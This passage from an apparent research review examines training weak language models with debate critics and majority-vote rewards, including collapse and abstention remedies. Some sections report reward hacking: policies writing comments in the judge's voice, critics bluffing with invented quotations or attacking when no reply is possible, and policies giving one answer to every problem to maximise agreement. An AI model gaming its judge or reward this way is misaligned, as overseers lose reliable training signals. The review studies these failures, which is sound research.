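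| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.

In every pairing, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this gap cannot explain why debate failed in two cases. A better predictor was whether the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones more accurately than the judge could from the solution alone. In the two failed cases, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pair). Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs also used more capable models.

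The two unsuccessful judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, depending on the format. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31% of cases and mostly summarised what the critic had said. The successful judges kept checking at high rates.

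Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. These experiments measured verdicts without training on them, so rebuttals might still help in training.

In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics and look at how much judges relied on the critic. In the three pairings they analysed, the judge was right 78% to 90% of the time when the critic was right, but only 47% to 56% of the time when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the difference, but the researchers suspect that judges often just endorsed the critic.

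The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. In mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a full debate, compared with 0.682 after consultancy, where the advocacy is one-sided, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no advocacy.

One reader of the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards balanced verdicts. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using J, the gap in acceptance rates, and still found significant gains in the pairings where debate had helped. They accepted the reader's other objection, that a critic free to agree makes the method a grading aid rather than an adversarial debate.

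The grid puzzles show that a poor solver can sometimes judge well. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them, yet as a judge it scored 0.719 (guessing would score about 0.5) when it saw just the solution, and 0.896 when it also saw the critic's opening statement. One likely reason is that each puzzle includes worked examples, so the judge can test a proposed rule on them. But the solutions and criticism came from a model that solved five times as many puzzles.

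When the critic and judge are copies of the same weak model, the critic has no advantage over the judge. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 36% of cases, both are wrong in 16%, and they disagree in 48%. If the judge picks one of their answers at random whenever they disagree, it is still right only 60% of the time.

A copy can help if it finds an objection that the judge would have missed but can check. Suppose the model notices the overlap in the counting problem in 30% of its attempts and always recognises it when a critic points it out. A judge working alone then rejects the answer 53 in 30% of cases. Adding a critic that makes an independent attempt raises the rate to 51%. This works only if the judge checks objections and dismisses unfounded ones, and the weakest judges in these experiments often didn't check.

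### Shared errors and peer pressure

Real models' errors are correlated, even when the models come from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 cases in which an automated judge had wrongly graded answers to health questions. Three other language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Combining the three models' verdicts didn't remove the shared errors. In 84 cases where a decision model was confidently wrong, their middle verdict matched the error 73 times.

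Copies of one policy are likely to share even more of their mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models checking their own solutions, solutions from related models, and solutions from unrelated models. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that checking across model families is particularly effective. Self-play loses this benefit because all participants have the same parameters.

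A similar pattern appears when models check their own test cases for computer programs. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), QwQ-32B correctly judged up to 90% of official test cases, all of which were valid. But when models judged cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting faulty ones. A model that writes a faulty case because it misunderstands the problem can accept the case for the same reason.

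Peers' answers can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, gave models with 3 to 14 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and simulated peer answers. Qwen models kept 67% of their correct answers at 3 billion parameters and 74% at 14 billion. Overall, the models lost more correct answers than they gained.

Models were easier to mislead when they had reason to trust their peers. When the peers proposed the most plausible wrong option, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 67.5% of its correct answers if those peers had always disagreed with it in earlier rounds, but only 54% if they had always agreed. Copies of one policy agree often, so they may seem trustworthy to one another even when they share the same false belief.

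Peer influence helped as well as harmed. When the 14-billion-parameter model was wrong and trusted peers gave the correct answer, it switched to that answer 72.5% of the time. It gave up a correct answer for a plausible wrong one less often, in 46% of cases. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't directly measure q, but they suggest that the model was doing more than copying its peers. A weak policy could benefit from this difference because it has few correct answers to lose, provided that its peers produce correct answers often enough.

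### Biases of position and identity

Judges also react to features unrelated to an answer's content. In the *Mind the Gap* tournaments, models chose the first answer 56% of the time on average, and the rate varied between models and rounds. Randomising the order stops this bias from consistently favouring one answer, but the bias still adds noise.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) measured several such biases among 12 language models that answered 420 questions and graded one another on a ten-point scale. The model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others.

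In self-play, a judge's preference for its own answers matters less when it compares two answers, because both come from the same policy. The preference can do more harm when the judge rates a single answer, because it makes the judge more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Mind the Gap*, every model gave its own work ten out of ten more often than any other score.

### When peer scores track accuracy

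Despite these biases, peer scores can be a good guide to which models are more accurate. Margalit and colleagues also applied their method to questions with known answers. Across the 12 models, average peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models' scores for themselves were less informative, with a correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

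The participants were far from weak. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and most of the models solved nearly all of the mathematics problems. A high correlation between average scores also says little about how well a judge can assess one answer. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers with probability a and correct ones with probability a + J. A model with accuracy p then has an average acceptance rate of

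a + Jp.

This is a straight line in p. If a and J are the same for all models, then with enough questions the correlation approaches 1 for any positive J, however small. The result is therefore good evidence that these judges favour correct answers, but it does not show that they do so strongly enough to train a weak policy.

Results are less favourable for rankings on individual questions. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4o and Claude models rank one another's anonymous answers and compared the results with rankings based on human votes. On one general test set, the average correlation was 0.367 for the best method of combining the rankings and 0.313 for the best single judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, reached only 0.024. Agreement was strongest in mathematics. These figures measure agreement with an overall human ranking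 of the models, which only indirectly indicates whether a particular answer is correct.

A stronger judge can help a weak solver considerably. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter mathematics solutions, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. But the models in the study solved these problems 70% to 80% of the time on average, so the judge had many correct answers to choose from. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved accuracy by more than about ten points.

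## Using agreement among peers as the reward

A policy can learn from its copies without using any of them as a judge. The simplest way is to reward their most common answer. This avoids relying on weak judges, but it works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

### From a vote to a reward

The policy generates a group of solutions to one problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. An algorithm such as GRPO then uses these rewards to update the policy. Because the method needs no answer key, researchers often apply it directly to test problems, a practice they call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

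Suppose five of eight solutions to the counting problem end in 53, one ends in the correct answer, 47, and two end in other numbers. The vote makes 53 the label, so under GRPO each solution ending in 53 gets an advantage of +0.77, and the one ending in 47 gets −1.29. If the solutions were graded against the answer key instead, the one ending in 47 would get +2.65.

He and colleagues prove a theorem about where this process leads. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Let s be the share of solutions that end in the majority answer. The policy that best meets the objective has the new share

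s′ = s·e^(1/β) / (s·e^(1/β) + 1 − s).

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) each round. With β = 1, a policy that answers 53 in 60% of its attempts would do so in 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. The share of 47 would fall from 10% to 4.9%, 2.1% and 0.8% over the same rounds.

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins the vote in every round, which requires enough samples, and that every update raises that answer's probability. He and colleagues conclude that s then converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The final policy produces only solutions that end in the initial majority answer. This sharpening happens whether that answer is right or wrong. The stated rate is a best case, because a real gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum.

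The assumption of a stable winner suits a policy that clearly favours one answer. A weak policy may scatter its answers so widely that the winner among eight samples changes from round to round. GRPO gives more weight to answers that win with a smaller share of the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) for each rewarded solution when a fraction f of the group receives the reward. Each solution gets +0.82 if its answer wins with 60% of the votes, and +1.73 if it wins with two votes out of eight.

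### A lead is enough

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can produce a wrong label. The policy's favourite answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to produce a different winner from the policy's true favourite. They consider problems with only two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the favourite. The label is then wrong with probability

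U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

The majority vote differs from the model's most frequent answer, its favourite, with probability V. The resulting label is therefore wrong with probability V if the favourite is right, and 1 − V if the favourite is wrong. With m samples and a solve rate p, V is at most e^(−2m(p − 0.5)²). Drawing more samples therefore makes the vote more likely to match the favourite, even when the favourite is wrong. At a solve rate of 40%, a vote among nine samples picks the correct answer 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 does so about 5% of the time.

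With two possible answers, the correct one needs more than half of the probability. Most mathematics problems allow many wrong answers, which lowers the threshold. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, define the margin Δ as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. If Δ is positive, K answers are possible and the policy writes G solutions, the probability of a wrong label is at most

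(K − 1)·e^(−GΔ²/2).

Voting can therefore work at a solve rate of 10% and fail at 30%. The table shows the chance that a vote picks the correct answer for two hypothetical policies, with ties broken at random.

| Policy's answers | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% correct, 45 wrong answers at 2% each | 19% | 77% |
| 30% correct, one wrong answer at 40%, the rest scattered | 37% | 17% |

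More samples help the policy with the lower solve rate and harm the one with the higher solve rate. The lower-rate policy is still at risk, because with eight samples most of its labels are wrong, and a few unlucky rounds could turn one of its rare errors into its most common answer. The bound guarantees 95% reliability only from about 2,100 samples, so it gives little reassurance with eight.

How well agreement works as a reward depends on the pattern of a policy's errors. Careless arithmetic tends to scatter answers, while a shared misconception, such as forgetting the overlap, concentrates them. Harder problems seem to produce more concentrated errors, or at least to make the correct answer too rare to win. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of problems on which the majority was wrong rose sharply from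 easier to harder mathematics tests. The votes can't show which majorities are wrong, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy cannot generally identify its false majorities without outside supervision.

### Collapse

Wang and colleagues trained five small models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, without showing them the answers. The scores below are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

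| Model | Score before training | Score after majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

The two weakest models also collapsed under the three other methods tested, including the researchers' own. In the run they describe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost none of the labels were correct, yet agreement within each group rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score of 3.3% also looks like sharpening, because a model would get that score if it solved one of the 30 problems every time and never solved the others.

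A model with a higher starting score can still collapse. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with majority voting, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed from 43.5%. One possible reason is that wrong answers are more likely to match when they come from a fixed list of options.

Sharpening each problem separately cannot explain such losses, since problems with a correct majority should improve. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, point to a shortcut that works across problems. They tracked the number of different final answers per batch while training on mathematics problems with a voting reward. Accuracy first rose, then dropped sharply as the answers became less varied, until the policy gave the same answer to entire batches of unrelated problems. Such a policy earns the full reward because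 its answers always agree, whatever the question.

A milder version appeared in a test of reasoning about images. After majority-vote training, Vakada and colleagues' model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a photograph. Its overall score still rose, and the researchers found the pattern only by checking individual answers.

The decline can also come after a long period of success. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as an answer key. Later the reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the scores on three contests fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples, and tried four rewards based on the policy's confidence instead of votes. Nearly all settings eventually made the policy worse. The most stable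 one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

How long a model trains before its rewards collapse may indicate how much it can learn by reinforcement. He et al. recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were accurate, using settings chosen to speed up the collapse. This step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models, and models that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key. They present this as a test that needs no answer key, although measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires one.

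### Learning from wrong labels

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, but their theory predicts that both rewards strengthen existing preferences. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Only three answers changed, two from wrong to correct and one from correct to wrong.

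Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. The researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem to find problems where a wrong answer won more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on 32 problems, almost all with wrong majorities. Early on, one or two labels per step were correct, and after 100 steps none were. The model learned the wrong answers to its training problems, yet its scores improved on two other contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

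This is compatible with the collapse on AIME 2025, which also involved only about 30 problems, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems, and He and colleagues' model also ended up wrong on its training problems. The size of the training set probably affects performance on other problems. In He and colleagues' runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the policy also moved only half as far from its starting point as with 512.

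In a similar case, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 1.9%, and tested it on other problems. With plain majority voting as the reward, its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3% on AMC and from 50.0% to 58.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. But the share of AMC problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The model more often gave answers it could already produce, but it lost some that it had found only occasionally, which is a real drawback for a weak policy.

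Wrong labels can cause this kind of gain because sharpening spreads between problems. He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where most of the rewarded solutions were wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to correct. These were the same two problems it had come to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers there, and a general push towards confident answers was enough to produce them.

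Some of the gain has even less to do with mathematics. Vakada and colleagues examined their improvements on a set of diagram questions and found that the official program was extracting the model's answers much more successfully. On an audio test, about two thirds of the gain came from one type of question, about counting speech sounds.

Liao and colleagues report that majority voting raised the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B from 7.7% to 63.2% on MATH-500. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned version rose from 50.7% to 62.3%. The similar final scores suggest that much of the base model's improvement came from answering in the expected format.

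In a more extreme case, Qwen3-4B rose from 0.0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024 in Liao and colleagues' experiments. This probably isn't an exception to the rule that a solve rate of zero stays at zero. The experiments limited solutions to 2,560 tokens, so the initial score probably reflected unfinished solutions rather than a lack of skill. When Yan and colleagues allowed the same model 10,240 tokens on AIME 2025, it scored 38.9% before any training.

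Voting without training gives another way to estimate how much a model already knew. In Vakada and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% on MATH-500 with single answers and 73.4% with voting. After training, its single answers scored 76.7%, so training mainly taught the model to match the vote in one attempt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more over voting. It scored 56.0% with single answers, 65.5% with voting and 79.5% after training. Both models also improved by more than 20 percentage points on 4,500 problems that they had not trained on.

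Some of this may not be sharpening. Wang and colleagues' trained models solved some MATH-500 problems on which their majority answer was wrong before training, perhaps because reasoning learned on one problem carried over to another. But those models started with correct majorities on many related problems, and a policy with hardly any correct majorities has much less to transfer.

### Voting after a debate

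A debate might improve the labels by letting the copies correct one another before they vote. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, call their version Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). It works as follows:

1. Three copies of the model each write a solution.
2. Each copy reads the others' solutions and writes a revised one.
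3. The most common final answer becomes the label, which divides the revised solutions into a majority and a minority.
4. Training makes the majority's solutions more likely and, in most versions, the minority's less likely.

The copies cooperate here. Nobody wins by refuting an opponent, and no judge reads the exchange, so the reward still depends on agreement.

The researchers compared four ways of training on the results. Imitating the majority's solutions helped little. GRPO, which rewards new solutions for matching the label, did better. Two preference-learning methods, which use the text of both preferred and rejected solutions, usually produced the largest gains. The table shows single-answer accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems before and after training with one of these two methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

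| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 7.7% → 23.5% | 23.0% → 43.9% | 5.0% → 20.9% |
| Llama 3B | 27.9% → 40.7% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 23.9% → 45.0% |
| Phi 4B | 34.6% → 34.6% | 67.3% → 76.9% | 34.9% → 33.9% |
| Llama 8B | 22.9% → 46.0% | 57.9% → 77.4% | 29.7% → 51.2% |

The weakest model, Qwen 2B, improved on all three tests. This is some of the best evidence that debate consensus can help a policy that starts below 10% accuracy, but the low starting scores need scrutiny. Before training, Qwen 2B scored 7.7% on MATH with single answers and 32.4% with the majority answer after a debate. Voting cannot explain this increase, because at a solve rate of 7.7%, three independent attempts include a correct answer for at most 21% of problems. The second round must therefore have produced correct answers that were absent from the first.

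One likely reason is the limit of 256 tokens per response. A copy that runs out of space in the first round can continue from its peers' work in the second and reach an answer. The share of Qwen 2B's responses in GSM8K debates with no answer that the program could read fell from 13.8% before training to 0.6% afterwards. After training on the three mathematics sets together, the model's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 3.8% to 63.4%. Guessing among that test's five options would score about 20%, so the initial score must largely reflect a failure to give a usable answer. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements remained when they removed the token limit, and they attribute most of the gain to better reasoning.

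For Qwen 2B, debate consensus was not clearly better than a simple vote among first-round answers. Training on the vote with GRPO raised the model's accuracy by 18.0 points on MATH and 24.5 on GSM8K, compared with 16.7 and 23.8 for debate consensus with DPO. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Debate had a clear advantage for larger models. On GSM8K, the vote with GRPO lowered Llama 8B's accuracy by 13.5 points, while debate consensus raised it by 18.2.

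This comparison changes both the training algorithm and the source of the labels. When both methods used DPO, debate consensus did better for every model on both tests. It raised Qwen 2B's score on MATH by 16.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the other method. But the debate version also trained on solutions that models wrote after reading their peers' work, so better labels may not be the only cause.

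The weakest model, Qwen 2B, also reached little consensus. Before training, its three copies all gave different answers on 45.6% of GSM8K problems and the same answer on 13.4%. When all three answers differed, the label was a random choice among them. After training, all three answers differed on 19.8% of problems and matched on 43.4%.

Consensus labels were nearly as useful as correct answers for training Llama 8B. After training with GRPO, its debates reached 44.8% on MATH with consensus labels and 48.6% with correct ones, and the consensus labels did slightly better on GSM8K. The researchers say the method requires a sufficiently competent starting model and risks amplifying existing biases. Copies of the model that share a mistake may also agree on it more firmly after a debate.

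### Abstaining when the vote is split

A simple precaution is to withhold the reward when no answer has convincing support. Yan and colleagues accept the top answer as the label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers with less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was more uncertain than average while writing them. This condition protects rare correct answers, which the model tends to write with more confidence than wrong ones.

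These abstention rules give mixed results on the earlier examples. They reject the wrong answer that has 40% of the votes when the correct one has 30%, because the lead is too small. They also reject the correct answer that has 10% when the errors are scattered, so the policy loses a useful label. In the counting problem, the wrong answer, 53, has 60% of the votes and passes both tests, so the policy is still rewarded for it.

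Qwen2.5-3B started at 1.9% on AIME 2025 and reached 8.4% with the full method, compared with 2.6% with plain voting. The penalties on unlikely answers mattered more than abstaining. The score fell to 1.2% without the penalties, which is below the start, and to 3.9% without the strict voting rule. A weak policy may find it easier to recognise some of its bad answers than to identify a good one. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 8.4% corresponds to two or three solved problems.

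Abstaining too often can leave a policy with little to learn from. On Minerva, a set of science problems that require specialised knowledge, the same model scored 29.5% with abstention and 31.6% with plain voting. Yan and colleagues suggest its answers were so scattered that the method rarely accepted a label. Some correct answers also appeared in several equivalent forms, which split their votes.

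Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. They also store solutions from problems where the policy's answers were once unanimous, and train on them again if the most common answer later changes. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it still collapsed on AIME 2025 for the two models that began below 1%.

Another remedy is meant to stop the policy from repeating one answer to every problem. Ye and colleagues calculate the reward from the final answers but exclude the answer tokens from the update, so training changes only the reasoning before them. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the votes. To get more votes with less computation, they show the policy pairs of its solutions and ask only for a short final answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 46.9% to 67.3%, compared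 with 59.6% at the best point of majority-vote training and 68.3% when trained with an answer key. The policy can no longer earn its reward by making one number more likely on every problem, but it can still learn the faulty reasoning that leads to 53.

### Checking votes with a tool

None of these remedies adds information from outside the policy. Liao and colleagues add some by running code. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes. The reward still goes to the answer with the most votes.

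In the counting problem, a program could test every number from 1 to 100 and return 47. If a solution confirmed this way counts as ten votes, one confirmed 47 outvotes five unconfirmed 53s. But the program has to test the problem itself rather than repeat the solution's arithmetic. If it just calculates 33 + 20, the interpreter returns 53, and the wrong majority answer gets the extra weight. The interpreter calculates reliably, but a language model still chooses what to calculate.

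The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Before training | Plain voting | Tool-checked voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

Tool checks added 4 to 5 points for the two models that began above 5%, but less than one point for the two that began below 1%, which is within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that extra votes help only when the policy has written a correct solution. On the easier MATH-500, where correct solutions are more common, the checks added about two points for each of the two weakest models.

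## Training debaters by reinforcement learning: the experiments and where they started

Debate training replaces the vote with an opponent and a judge. A policy can then earn a reward for a rare answer if it can defend the answer and the judge can follow the defence. Most experiments so far started with policies that already solved at least half of their problems. The few that used weaker models gave them help that a policy learning only from copies of itself would not have, such as an answer key or labels from a much stronger model.

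### Debaters with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. A debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the debate.

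Before self-play, the model learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. Self-play then raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, so the judge had more evidence. Rebuttals contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Across the trained versions, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% when the two sides argued without seeing each other's speeches.

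These results concern how much a judge can learn from debaters. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment does not show whether debate makes a model better at finding answers.

### A capable solver and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its own answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those of the AIME mathematics contest, holding out half for validation. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

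The researchers compared three rewards. The table shows the highest validation accuracy that each one produced.

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer against the key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It had a larger effect after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop these tricks, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful because a team without an answer key cannot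 tell when accuracy has peaked.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable and because only half of each batch trained the solver. They compared earlier and later versions of both players and found that the critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters repeatedly learn and forget how to expose lies.

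The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The policy's high starting solve rate also matters. At 65%, about 46% of answer pairs are informative, compared with 3.9% at a solve rate of 2%. The judge therefore had many chances to reward correctness before the policy learned to exploit the judge.

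Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once made the policy exploit it faster. When the policy instead had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell sharply, perhaps because formatting took effort that the model needed for the mathematics.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Training can also reward a critic for misleading the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

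Although one prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, this did not keep it honest. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded for rejections. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, and also to quibble about a problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

The critic got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy under the weakened judge considerably, almost to the level of the normal judge without rebuttals. Rebuttals made no difference under the normal judge. The solver in these experiments could do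 the mathematics, and a weak policy's rebuttals would probably be less useful.

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, placed fewer restrictions on the critic. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the harder problems in MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model could already solve most of MATH, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the researchers made it artificially weak by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

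Accuracy on unseen problems rose during debate training, ending between that of a solver with no critic and that of a solver trained with an answer key. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, while the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and attack it in its second turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the solver without a critic. The gain from debate is therefore less certain than the judge hacking, which appeared with both judges they tried.

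Accuracy can rise while the verdicts get worse because training compares each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose that 80% of a policy's solutions are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are right. After the critic learns to attack everything, the judge accepts 30% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, and only 42% of its verdicts are right. But J, the gap between the two acceptance rates, has fallen only from 0.3 to 0.2, so correct solutions still earn more on average. Learning would stop if the attacks left the judge equally likely to accept correct and wrong solutions, because J would be 0.

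### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed model as the critic and got results no better than without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

The research group Arcadia Alignment found no such need in a 2026 experiment that imitated training without changing any weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the exchanges. Selecting high-scoring solutions simulated training the solver, and selecting the most damaging critiques simulated training the critic.

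The strength of the selection depends on how many samples compete. If N solutions have ranks from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, choosing the best of n random draws selects the solution of rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw.

The main test used 28 programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved them less than 60% of the time. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, which is a form of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect and raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

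The two findings about fixed critics may be compatible. A solver in training might learn a trick on some problems, such as writing in the judge's voice, and apply it to all of them to defeat a fixed critic. Selection cannot reproduce this because it works on one problem at a time. The Arcadia researchers note this limitation and add that stronger selection or harder problems might show a benefit from improving the critic. Their sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

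Selection also depends on coverage, because if all 50 solutions are wrong, there is no correct one to select. When the researchers repeated the test on randomly chosen problems, they included only those that Sonnet 4.6 had solved at least once in 50 attempts.

A critic that can identify wrong solutions is not necessarily persuasive. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the true labels while keeping the solver fixed. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. In tests without training, Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does. The slow improvement suggests that this advantage may still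 be hard to turn into a training signal.

### Low accuracy caused by an instruction

One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments resembles debate training from a weak start. They told the solver to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy began much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the same peak as in ordinary runs, both with and without a critic.

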